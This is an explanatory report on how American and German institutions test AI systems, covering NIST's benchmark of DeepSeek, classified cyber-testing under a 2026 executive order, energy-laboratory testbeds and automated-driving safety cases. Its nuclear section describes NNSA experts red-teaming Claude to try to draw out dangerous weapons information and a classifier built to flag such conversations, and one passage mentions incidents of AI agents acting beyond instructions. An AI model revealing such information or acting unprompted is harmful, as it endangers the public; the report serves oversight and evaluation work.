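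The figure of eight months is less certain than the narrow interval suggests. The American frontier rose by roughly 460 points over those months, so 28 points correspond to about two weeks. The choice of benchmarks affects the estimate far more. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its model was about level with two-month-old American models.

Nearly all of the difference comes from three benchmarks. GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek by an average of 35 percentage points on the hacking test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but by only 4 points on the other six. The centre weighted the five subjects equally, which gives these three benchmarks half of the total weight among the nine in the table, although the full calculation also used others. The centre ran DeepSeek on only some of the hacking tasks and estimated its score for the whole test from those.

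The centre's staff built PortBench and keep it private, while ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks have reached only a few outsiders. The published scores don't settle why DeepSeek's model did worse on unseen tasks than on public tests. DeepSeek may have trained it on material close to the public tests, in which case the results are a good argument for sealed data. Another possibility is that the model is weaker at long tasks that require many steps. The same may be true of GPT-5.4 mini, which also does well on the public tests and has almost the same scores as DeepSeek on hacking and PortBench.

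The lag might also be larger or smaller with a higher token limit. The centre allowed 1 million tokens, by a weighted count, for each hacking task, whereas Britain's AISI allows up to 50 million for its harder puzzles. The cost comparison covers only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out what a customer would pay for tasks a model fails.

### What the two sides share

In January 2026 the centre published draft guidance called *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which NIST numbers AI 800-2. It applies to tests in which a program gives a model fixed tasks and scores the answers. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at companies that develop or use AI and at outside testing firms. The guidance is voluntary and has three parts:

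- Evaluators should first decide what they want to find out and choose benchmarks that fit.
- They should then set up and run the test properly.
- Afterwards, they should analyse the results and report them so that others can understand and repeat the work.

The centre wrote the guidance, drawing on measurement research from NIST and elsewhere and on its own experience of testing frontier models with American companies. The clearest common ground is in the statistics. In the companion guidance, AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues tested their statistical models on the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. These statistical models belong to the same family as the formula the centre used for DeepSeek. Both include an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each task.

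The DeepSeek report follows most of the draft's general advice. It states the purpose, settings and limits, and gives an uncertainty for each model's overall ability. Its summary of results gives no uncertainties for individual benchmark scores, which readers are more likely to quote.

The centre has also used NIST's older work on computer security. In October 2026 it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in publishing ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents do things nobody told them to do. The practices build on NIST's cybersecurity framework and its guide to incident response. An AI company's security staff will already know both, so they can add the new practices to their existing procedures.

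It is harder to find out who uses AI 800-2. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), written for the international network of AI institutes, refers evaluators to it for more detail on testing AI agents. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a coalition of civil rights groups praised the attempt to make evaluations valid and repeatable and asked NIST to expand the work. These are signs of interest, but they don't show that companies test their models differently. NIST's news pages listed no final version as of early December 2026.

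Government purchasing may be the best way to get AI 800-2 used more widely. The centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, to support evaluations of AI before agencies adopt it. If the GSA required suppliers to report tests as AI 800-2 recommends, suppliers would have a commercial reason to do so.

The centre has moved on to a harder kind of test, which measures "uplift", or how much a model helps people do something beyond what they could do already. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for comments by February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring it. A month earlier, the company Scale AI had released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the centre. The best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first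 AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). DualChem measures what models know, whereas measuring uplift would require giving similar people the same task with and without the model and comparing how well they do.

Scale holds back DualChem's data so that models can't learn the answers. AITE follows the same reasoning, but NIST's overview of AITE doesn't mention the frontier centre. The two sides seem to have built their sealed tests separately, when they could have shared the secure computers and the rules for submitting models.

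### Money and staff

Congress set aside up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute in its 2024 budget. NIST received about $1.5 billion in total that year, most of it for work unrelated to AI. The older part of NIST spreads its AI testing over several programmes, so the cost of that testing is hard to separate out. Britain's AISI has £66 million a year, several times what Congress gave the American institute.

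The centre makes up for some of this by relying on partners. Companies supply the models, other agencies lend specialists, and Scale built the chemistry test. This is efficient, but Scale also sells testing services, so it gains if governments decide they need more tests of the kind it makes.

NIST's older measurement side is also short of capacity, and NIST says the scope and timing of every phase of AITE depend on capacity. In June 2025, one of its laboratories, its standards coordination office and several other offices had acting heads (NIST, 2025). Acting heads can run existing tests, but they are less likely to commit an agency to hundreds of new ones. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's "gutting of agencies" undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI.

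### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which moved the most sensitive testing away from NIST. The order directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer of such a model for up to 30 days' access before its first release to "trusted partners". These are companies that get the model early to strengthen their defences.

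A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report. The centre was to continue testing and share its findings inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work the centre was already doing.

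After the pause began, the centre published assessments of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which came out in June and August, and reported on a joint exercise with Britain's AISI. Either officials had lifted the pause, or it never applied to Chinese models.

Criticism also came from the president's own party. The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

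The White House finished its testing framework by the August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*) but had still not released it on 10 September (CBS News, 2026). That month a non-profit watchdog sued the government for information about what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Law360, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). The government gave 132 pages of records to Protect Democracy, a group that had gone to court for them, but they revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

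The tests are officially voluntary, but in the same month as the order, the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest model and asked OpenAI to limit its next release to government-approved users. Semafor called the new reviews "nominally voluntary". A company considering refusing a test knows that the government can delay its product in other ways.

### Security and public confidence

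The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. Officials worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Attackers could learn from a detailed report which model to use and which weaknesses it finds most easily. Developers could also train their models on published test questions. The NSA may also be using knowledge of real attacks that it can't reveal.

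These reasons justify secrecy about the tasks and some of the results. They are less convincing for the rest of the framework, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from rules about who runs the tests, how long a review takes, what happens when a model exceeds the threshold and how a company can challenge a mistake.

Testers can also publish results without revealing their tasks, as NIST has done for years with face recognition. Britain's AISI did the same with hacking tests, which involve much more dangerous material than photographs of faces, when it reported on Mythos Preview.

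The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects mainly to the NSA's director both helping to set the standard and deciding which models meet it, because no outsider with the necessary expertise can then catch an error. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, as no public criteria exist.

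These research centres take no money from the developers they would assess, and they already have secure buildings and staff experienced in such work. But many depend on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of industry than of the government. They could find technical errors and still leave the public no better informed. NIST could reduce that problem by publishing a short statement after each review, giving the type of test, the model version and whether an outside assessor agreed with the result. It would first need permission from the White House.

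## US energy laboratories: testing AI for nuclear risk and power grids

NIST can write its own tests of AI models' hacking abilities, but it relies on the US Department of Energy to find out what the models reveal about nuclear weapons. The department has 17 national laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work mainly for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Others study subjects such as reactors, power grids and basic physics.

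The Department of Energy and NIST divided the work in the summer of 2024. Under the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), the department leads classified and unclassified tests for nuclear and radiological threats. NIST leads unclassified tests for most other dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and negotiates with companies for both agencies' access to their models. NIST's staff can learn classified results only if they have a security clearance and need to know. The agreement isn't legally binding, and each agency must pay for its own part.

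### Why weapons experts have to mark the answers

A program can score a hacking test by checking whether the model found the hidden flag. Scoring an answer about nuclear weapons takes someone who knows whether it is correct and whether it would help someone build one. A person without that knowledge might be alarmed by an answer that is wrong or already in physics textbooks, or might overlook a detail that the government keeps secret because the answer sounds dull.

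A company's own staff can't reliably tell these apart, and the experts who can aren't free to explain the difference. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, inside or outside government. A full marking scheme for testing an AI model for nuclear risk would therefore be secret too.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began working with NNSA on this problem in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) describes how NNSA's experts red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet by trying to make it reveal dangerous information. They worked in a top-secret computing environment, and Anthropic believed no frontier model had been placed in one before. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been available to the public since June 2024.

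### The nuclear classifier

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic built a safeguard called a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, as a spam filter does with email. Their classifier separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out that AI companies can struggle to tell a legitimate researcher from someone who wants to learn how to build a bomb.

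NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic, which used it to build the classifier. Because Anthropic could not share its users' private conversations and NNSA could not share secrets, Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial prompts based on NNSA's examples. It sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. The test set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

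Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and that 96.2% of its labels were correct. The company didn't publish the number of harmful and harmless prompts, but these figures are enough to estimate it. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so if h is the harmful share of the test set,

$$(1-0.948)\,h = 1-0.962, \quad\text{which gives } h \approx 0.73$$

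In a set of 300 prompts, about 220 would be harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier would have missed 11 of the harmful ones. The 95% Wilson intervals would then be about 91% to 97% for the detection rate and zero to nearly 5% for the false-alarm rate. The second interval reaches nearly 5% because 80 harmless prompts are too few to rule out fairly common false alarms. Both intervals assume independent prompts, but prompts generated from the same examples probably resemble one another. The results may also be too favourable if Anthropic adjusted the classifier on the same prompts it used for the final count.

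A small false-alarm rate matters because most people who ask about nuclear weapons mean no harm. Suppose one in every 1,000 conversations on the subject is harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would catch 95 harmful ones and flag 999 harmless ones, or about ten false alarms for each harmful conversation it caught.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's real traffic. When the Middle East was in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. This design is sensible because false alarms from a low-compute first filter are acceptable if a more careful system checks them before anyone acts.

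Anthropic has less evidence about harmful conversations that the classifier misses in real use. Its best evidence came by accident, when the company's red-teamers sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts without knowing that the classifier was running. The classifier caught them. This was a fair blind test, but Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts the red-teamers sent or how well they had disguised their purpose.

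Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, objects to the whole project. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The institute reports that she considers Anthropic's promise "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a model is limited by its training data, so if Claude was never trained on nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

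Her objection is strongest if the danger lies in particular secrets. But a model could also help someone by collecting scattered public information, correcting mistakes or working out things that were not in its training data. NNSA's experts tested whether Claude could do any of this in 2024, but their findings aren't public. Outsiders can't tell from the classifier's results how much danger there was to begin with.

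The partnership also depended on politics. By early March 2026, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out, after the company refused to allow the military unrestricted use of Claude. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the energy department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. Anthropic can run the classifier without the government, but it needs NNSA to update the warning signs and to have cleared experts check a new model.

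### Mjölnir and Stormbreaker

Most knowledge of power grids is not secret, but testers cannot let an untested AI system make mistakes on a grid that supplies real customers, so they need a realistic substitute. Lawrence Livermore has built two such substitutes with the energy department's cybersecurity office, CESER.

Mjölnir, which opened in April 2026, tests AI models that help to plan or run a grid. Users upload a model and attack it. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), the tests measure how likely the model is to behave wrongly or unsafely, how likely it is to leak private data, and how it performs when something has failed or an attacker has got in. For example, a utility choosing between two programs that forecast electricity demand could slightly falsify the weather data and see which forecast worsened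 more.

Stormbreaker followed in July 2026 and extends Mjölnir to language models and agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Its test environments represent power systems and operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as switches and turbines. Grid operators can find out how well an AI system helps defend a network and how much it would help an attacker. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods.

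With the first, "configuration transfer", testers change one or more parts of the set-up and measure the effect. An ordinary benchmark changes only the model, but Stormbreaker's users can also change the instructions, prompts, skill guidance, tools and environment. With three options for each of these six parts, there are 729 combinations. Changing one part at a time from a fixed starting point takes only 13 set-ups, but it would miss cases where the effect of one change depends on another, such as a tool that improves one model's results and worsens another's.

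In the second method, "limit discovery", testers make a scenario harder until the model fails. This can mislead if they try each level only once. If a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of ten levels, difficulty has no effect on it, but there is still a 65% chance that it fails at one of them and the testers would record a limit that doesn't exist. Testers need to repeat each level and report the success rate.

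Mjölnir and Stormbreaker are meant for utilities, grid operators, suppliers and national laboratories. Other organisations can ask to take part, and those interested in Stormbreaker must email the department. Neither announcement gives results, the size of the simulated grids or the names of the models tested, so utilities have no published scores to help them decide whether to trust a product.

Other researchers have published more about how such tests can work. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (2026), researchers connected an agent to ExaGO, a program that calculates how electricity flows through a grid. They planned tests on four sizes of simulated grid, measured in buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect:

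| Buses | What the grid represents |
|---|---|
| 100 | The average in the best earlier studies |
| 1,000 | A mid-sized utility |
| 10,000 | A large transmission operator |
| 100,000 | Transmission and local distribution combined |

The largest grids in earlier published studies had about 100 to 200 buses, far fewer than a mid-sized utility's grid has.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) scores more than an AI agent's final answer. Agents look for combinations of failures that would overload a grid, propose remedies and check them in a simulator. A grid with 1,000 components has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 166 million possible groups of three, so an agent can't simulate them all and has to choose well. The benchmark records how the agent uses its limited number of checks, whether it repeats any and whether evidence supports its report. If two agents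 find the same dangerous failure but only one checks its remedy, an engineer has good reason to trust only that one.

Idaho National Laboratory, another Department of Energy laboratory, has a real test grid that handles up to 138 kilovolts, the voltage of a regional transmission line. According to *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025), the laboratory plans to use it to test AI-enhanced equipment, such as protective relays that automate some of their controls. Simulation is better for trying thousands of set-ups cheaply, but it always leaves something out, and the test grid can show whether equipment responds as it did in simulation. Suppliers at the laboratory's first workshop admitted that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of their AI tools. Idaho's programme is voluntary, so a supplier that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

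### The TRAINS Taskforce

NIST's frontier centre set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the first members:

- the Department of Defense, including the NSA and the department's digital and AI office;
- the energy department, with ten of the 17 national laboratories;
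- CISA, the cybersecurity agency, and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security;
- the National Institutes of Health.

NIST's centre chairs the task force, which by May 2026 had participants from more than ten agencies. They are supposed to develop new tests together, assess risks and red-team models. Their subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

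The laboratories contribute people and computers. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* lists dedicated AI testbeds at seven laboratories, on computers approved for various levels of secrecy. The department lends the testbeds to other agencies and uses some for red-teaming. A chemist at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten laboratories (PNNL, 2024), could in principle grade answers that nobody at NIST is qualified to judge.

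Little is known about what TRAINS has produced. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, which mistook the 18-month-old task force for a new body, reported that TRAINS hadn't disclosed its benchmarks by May 2026. NIST's centre doesn't say how many of its own evaluations involved the laboratories. TRAINS may have done a lot of useful work or mostly arranged meetings.

### Checking classified tests

Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because a published list of nuclear questions with correct answers would be more dangerous than most models. But secret tests can contain ordinary mistakes. The questions may be too easy, or the testers may give the model too little time or too few tokens. Britain's AISI found that such limits can make a large difference to hacking scores. Mistakes like these could lead the government to conclude that a model is safe when it isn't, and nobody outside would notice.

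Under the Federation of American Scientists' plan for outside assessment of classified cyber tests, cleared officials would still make the final decision. A similar arrangement could work for testing AI models for nuclear risk. Los Alamos and Livermore have long reviewed each other's weapon designs. One lab could repeat the other's test of a model and mark the answers without seeing the first set of marks. NNSA could then publish how often the two labs agreed, along with the model version and token limit, without revealing anything about weapons. The main drawback is that this would take up the time of experts who are already scarce.

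The classifier shows that partial openness is possible. NNSA found a way to share some of its knowledge with a company, and the company published error rates that outsiders can examine. The case for openness is stronger for the grid testbeds, because results from an invented grid don't expose the weaknesses of a real one, which a utility may want to keep private.

### Laboratories as customers and partners

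In August 2025 Los Alamos began running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. NNSA (2025) announced that all three weapons laboratories would use the models for work such as studying how plutonium ages. OpenAI's models already had hundreds of applications across the national laboratories. Los Alamos had earlier worked with OpenAI to assess the models' reasoning and improve their safety, according to the same announcement. The laboratory is therefore a tester, customer and partner of the same company. Livermore has a similar relationship with Anthropic. It uses Claude for research that includes nuclear deterrence, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Claude for Enterprise expands deployment at Lawrence Livermore*.

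The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, has extended these relationships. The energy department leads it and signed agreements that December with 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and NVIDIA (ExecutiveGov's *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed*). Anthropic's own multi-year partnership could affect work at all 17 laboratories, according to AllMind's *Working with the US Department of Energy*. Seven of the mission's 26 research challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security (Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*). Mjölnir is also part of the mission, so the same programme promotes AI in the energy sector and tests its safety there.

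The laboratories may also help build the models. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes a law that provides $150 million for laboratories and companies to train new AI models on the laboratories' archives and simulations. CSIS worries mainly about theft, because every partner that handles the data gives hackers another way in. A model's test score would also be inflated if a laboratory built the test from the same archive it had supplied for training.

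The energy department calls its testbeds a "neutral platform", and the claim has some merit. The laboratories are publicly funded, whereas France's LNE earns fees from the companies whose products it judges. The US laboratories also buy from several competing developers. A model's errors affect their own work, which gives them a good reason to look for those errors, and daily use teaches their scientists where a model tends to fail.

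That argument holds for reliability, and so for most of what Stormbreaker is meant to test. It is less convincing for nuclear risk, where the worry is that a model could provide too much information. Weapons scientists want a model that answers difficult questions about nuclear physics, but the public is safer if the same model refuses some of them. Developers can reduce this conflict by supplying a separate version for classified work. Even then, a laboratory with hundreds of applications built on one company's models would find it awkward to report that those models were dangerous.

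NNSA could separate the people who test models from those who depend on them, and publish each laboratory's agreements with developers. Testing by a weapons laboratory that doesn't use the model would be better still, but no such laboratory exists for OpenAI's models, because all three use them on the shared Venado supercomputer.

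## German research centres and the safety of automated driving

Since 2019, German carmakers and public research centres have worked on how to show that an automated car is safe enough before it drives among real pedestrians. Carmakers use machine learning, in which the car learns to recognise pedestrians from example pictures, because nobody can specify what a pedestrian looks like in every coat, posture and light. Without such a specification, the result is harder to check than a brake, for which engineers can specify what every part should do.

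### The institute and its partners

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) founded its Institute for AI Safety and Security in 2020 (Schab, 2026, *Frank Köster appointed Professor of AI Safety and Security*). The institute studies both accidental failures and attacks, mainly in transport, energy and aerospace, and can draw on DLR's decades of experience with certifying safety-critical systems. According to DLR's *The Institute for AI Safety and Security*, one of the institute's research questions is when regulators can authorise AI that may still change in use.

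The institute jointly leads Safe AI Engineering, which builds on an earlier project called KI Absicherung ("AI assurance"). Both projects use pedestrian detection as their example. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* and DLR's *Trustworthy autonomy* give the main facts:

| | KI Absicherung | Safe AI Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | July 2019 to June 2022 | March 2025 to February 2028 |
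| Leaders | Volkswagen, with Fraunhofer IAIS | DXC Luxoft, with DLR |
| Partners | 24 | 24 |
| Total budget | €41 million | €34.5 million |
| Federal funding | €19.2 million | €17.2 million |

Most of the partners are carmakers, their suppliers and technology firms, so the companies are helping to design the method that others will use to judge their products. The newer project also includes the Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute and TÜV AI.Lab, which comes from Germany's technical inspection industry (Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*). Their presence should make it harder for the partners to agree on a method merely because it is convenient for the companies.

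KI Absicherung's main product was an industry consensus on how to build a safety argument. Its partners planned to take the results to the committee writing ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI in road vehicles. The successor project, Safe AI Engineering, now applies that document, which KI Absicherung may therefore have influenced.

### From operating conditions to test evidence

Engineers begin with the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which they intend the system to work. For a city shuttle, these might be mapped streets with a speed limit of 50 km/h, by day or under street lighting, in dry weather or light rain. The domain limits what the engineers have to prove. If it excludes snow, they don't have to show that the shuttle can detect pedestrians in snow, but the shuttle must recognise snow and stop safely.

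An automated shuttle may fail to detect a person and hit them, or it may brake hard for a person who isn't there and be hit by the car behind. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken camera. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF, covers cases in which every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation, which is how most pedestrian detector failures occur.

Each hazard leads to a requirement. At 50 km/h, a shuttle travels about 7 metres during a half-second reaction time and another 14 metres while braking hard, so its detector must find a person at least 21 metres away. The requirement should also state how often the detector may be wrong and who counts as a pedestrian, including whether the term covers someone on a scooter or half hidden by a van.

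Engineers test the detector on pictures in which the position of every pedestrian is known. A detection counts as correct if the detector's box overlaps the true one closely enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Recall is the share of pedestrians that the detector finds.

Average recall gives missing a child five metres ahead the same weight as missing a distant figure on the pavement. Engineers therefore also split the results by distance, lighting and posture. If a detector misses large figures in the foreground, engineers may find that many of the people it missed were cyclists. The Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) is working on new metrics that focus on safety, according to its *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*.

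KI Absicherung worked with single pictures from a camera or a laser scanner, as Schwalbe (2023) explains in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*. A moving car takes 20 to 30 pictures a second, so it has several chances to see the same person. If its recall were 95% and its errors were independent, it would miss someone in five pictures in a row only about once in three million times. But a dark coat that hides a person in the first picture probably still hides them in the fifth, so the errors would not be independent. Safe AI Engineering has three use cases, which progress from static scenes to complex traffic.

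### Assembling the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. It breaks the main claim ("the detector is safe in this domain") into smaller ones about the data, the model and the rest of the vehicle, and supports each with evidence.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, show how engineers could put numbers on such an argument and revise them while the car drives. Their example, from Fraunhofer IKS, is a detector for the traffic cones that mark roadworks. In its test it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. They convert r successes and s failures into belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u):

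$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

This gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and Heinemann then increase the uncertainty because the test pictures may not be good enough.

During a drive, a monitor calculates the share of nearby cones that the detector missed in each picture and records a violation if that share exceeds a set limit. Confidence in the claim rises gradually while there are no violations and falls immediately when one occurs. In ordinary Bayesian updating, one violation after a long period without any would hardly change the estimate. The sharper response makes sense for safety because a violation may be the first sign that conditions have changed.

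The belief of 0.956 is the recall in another form, and it doesn't show whether that recall is high enough. If the requirement were 99%, the same test would be strong evidence that the detector falls short. The monitor also requires the position of every cone. The simulator supplies these positions, but on a real road engineers would have to find the missed cones with another sensor or by checking recordings afterwards.

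### Three million clean trials

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, engineers need about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total. Strictly speaking, they also have to start again whenever the software changes.

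Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, applied this rule to German traffic. In 2019 there were about four deaths per billion kilometres, or one per 250 million. A car maker would need about 750 million kilometres without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do better than that. To test only the car's perception, its engineers would need labelled pictures, and the most favourable estimate runs as follows:

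- One picture for every 10 metres of those 250 million kilometres makes 25 billion pictures.
- The factor of 3 for statistical evidence raises this to 75 billion.
- If people expect robots to be ten times safer than human drivers, the total is 750 billion.
- If errors of perception may cause at most half of the acceptable deaths, it is 1.5 trillion.

If each picture took five minutes to label and labellers earned the German minimum wage, the labelling would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output that year. Gottschalk and colleagues admit that the last two factors are assumptions. Without them, the cost would still be about €58 billion, far more than the €34.5 million budget of Safe AI Engineering.

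Redundancy looks like a way out. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same person only once in a million times, and engineers can test each detector with a few thousand trials. But the errors may be correlated. If each detector fails with probability p and the correlation between their failures is ρ,

$$P(\text{both fail})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

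Gottschalk and colleagues found correlations close to 0.6 even between networks with different designs and training data. At that correlation, the two detectors would both miss a pedestrian about 600 times in a million, so the second would prevent only 40% of the first's misses. The figure for real cars could be quite different, because the experiments used small academic image sets rather than road scenes. Giving the networks data from different sensors lowered the correlation, but not enough to allow the full reduction in test data.

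The monitor in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) requires a majority of separate perception systems to confirm each object in a safety zone and raises a flag if their reports differ too much. It can catch one system's mistake, but if every system misses the same pedestrian, it has no reports of that pedestrian to compare.

### Scenarios and what simulation leaves out

Waiting for dangerous situations to happen on the road wastes almost all of the distance driven. If a child runs out from behind a parked van once in every 100,000 kilometres, a test car would have to drive 100 million kilometres to encounter 1,000 such cases. Engineers can simulate 1,000 of them in an afternoon and vary the child's speed, the light and the position of the van.

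To get a failure rate for real traffic, researchers multiply the frequency of each scenario by the chance that the car fails in it, and add up the results. If a scenario involving a child occurs once every 100,000 kilometres, and the car hits the child in one of every 1,000 simulations, the scenario contributes one collision per 100 million kilometres. If the scenario is really ten times as common, the true figure is one per 10 million. The total omits any scenario that nobody thought of, however dangerous.

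In their slides, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2024), of DLR's institute, distinguish between all possible scenarios, relevant scenarios and scenarios for which data is available. Their example of a relevant scenario without data is a pedestrian, almost invisible in bad light, who suddenly crosses the road. Synthetic images can fill some of these gaps. KI Absicherung produced a synthetic dataset with labels for the pedestrians' positions and surroundings, and built some scenes specifically to cover conditions that might confuse a detector. DFKI, the German research centre for AI and one of the partners, does not claim in its description of the dataset that it is complete or free of bias.

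A synthetic picture can also look realistic to a person but fail to trigger the mistakes a detector would make on a real camera image. Engineers have to check for this by running the same detector on matching real and synthetic scenes, which is another reason they need road data. Real pedestrians also react to the car, and may hesitate because the driver's seat is empty, while simulated ones follow a program.

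### Evidence from Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo, which runs taxis in American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Ten test cars driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would need about 103 years to cover that distance.

Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, than human drivers in the same areas. The second figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Such a small count makes the exact reduction uncertain, but it is unlikely to be less than about 85%.

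The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own study of about 50 million driverless miles. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* puts the rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police 68% below that of human drivers. In San Francisco the difference was only 35%, whereas Waymo's own figure for injury crashes there is 90%. Both figures can be right because the studies cover different periods and types of crash, but the size of the benefit depends on which crashes are counted.

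The record doesn't yet show that Waymo reduces deaths. Its cars have driven about 437 million kilometres. Even if nobody had died over that distance, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the death rate at one per 146 million kilometres, which is worse than the average for German traffic. Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes.

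The comparison also leaves out freeways. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction area near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it on 11 November (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

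It was the second pause of the year. Similar incidents had led to the first, in May, and Waymo had recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June and changed their software (Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026)). Freeway rides had gradually resumed from late July, according to Sataua.

A low crash rate in one operational design domain is weak evidence of safety in another, and roadworks can change a familiar road overnight. The failures did not appear in the crash figures, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. The regulator acted on a leading indicator, a sign of danger that comes before the harm. A monitor like the one Herd and Heinemann designed for traffic cones could count such indicators, if someone could verify them on a real road.

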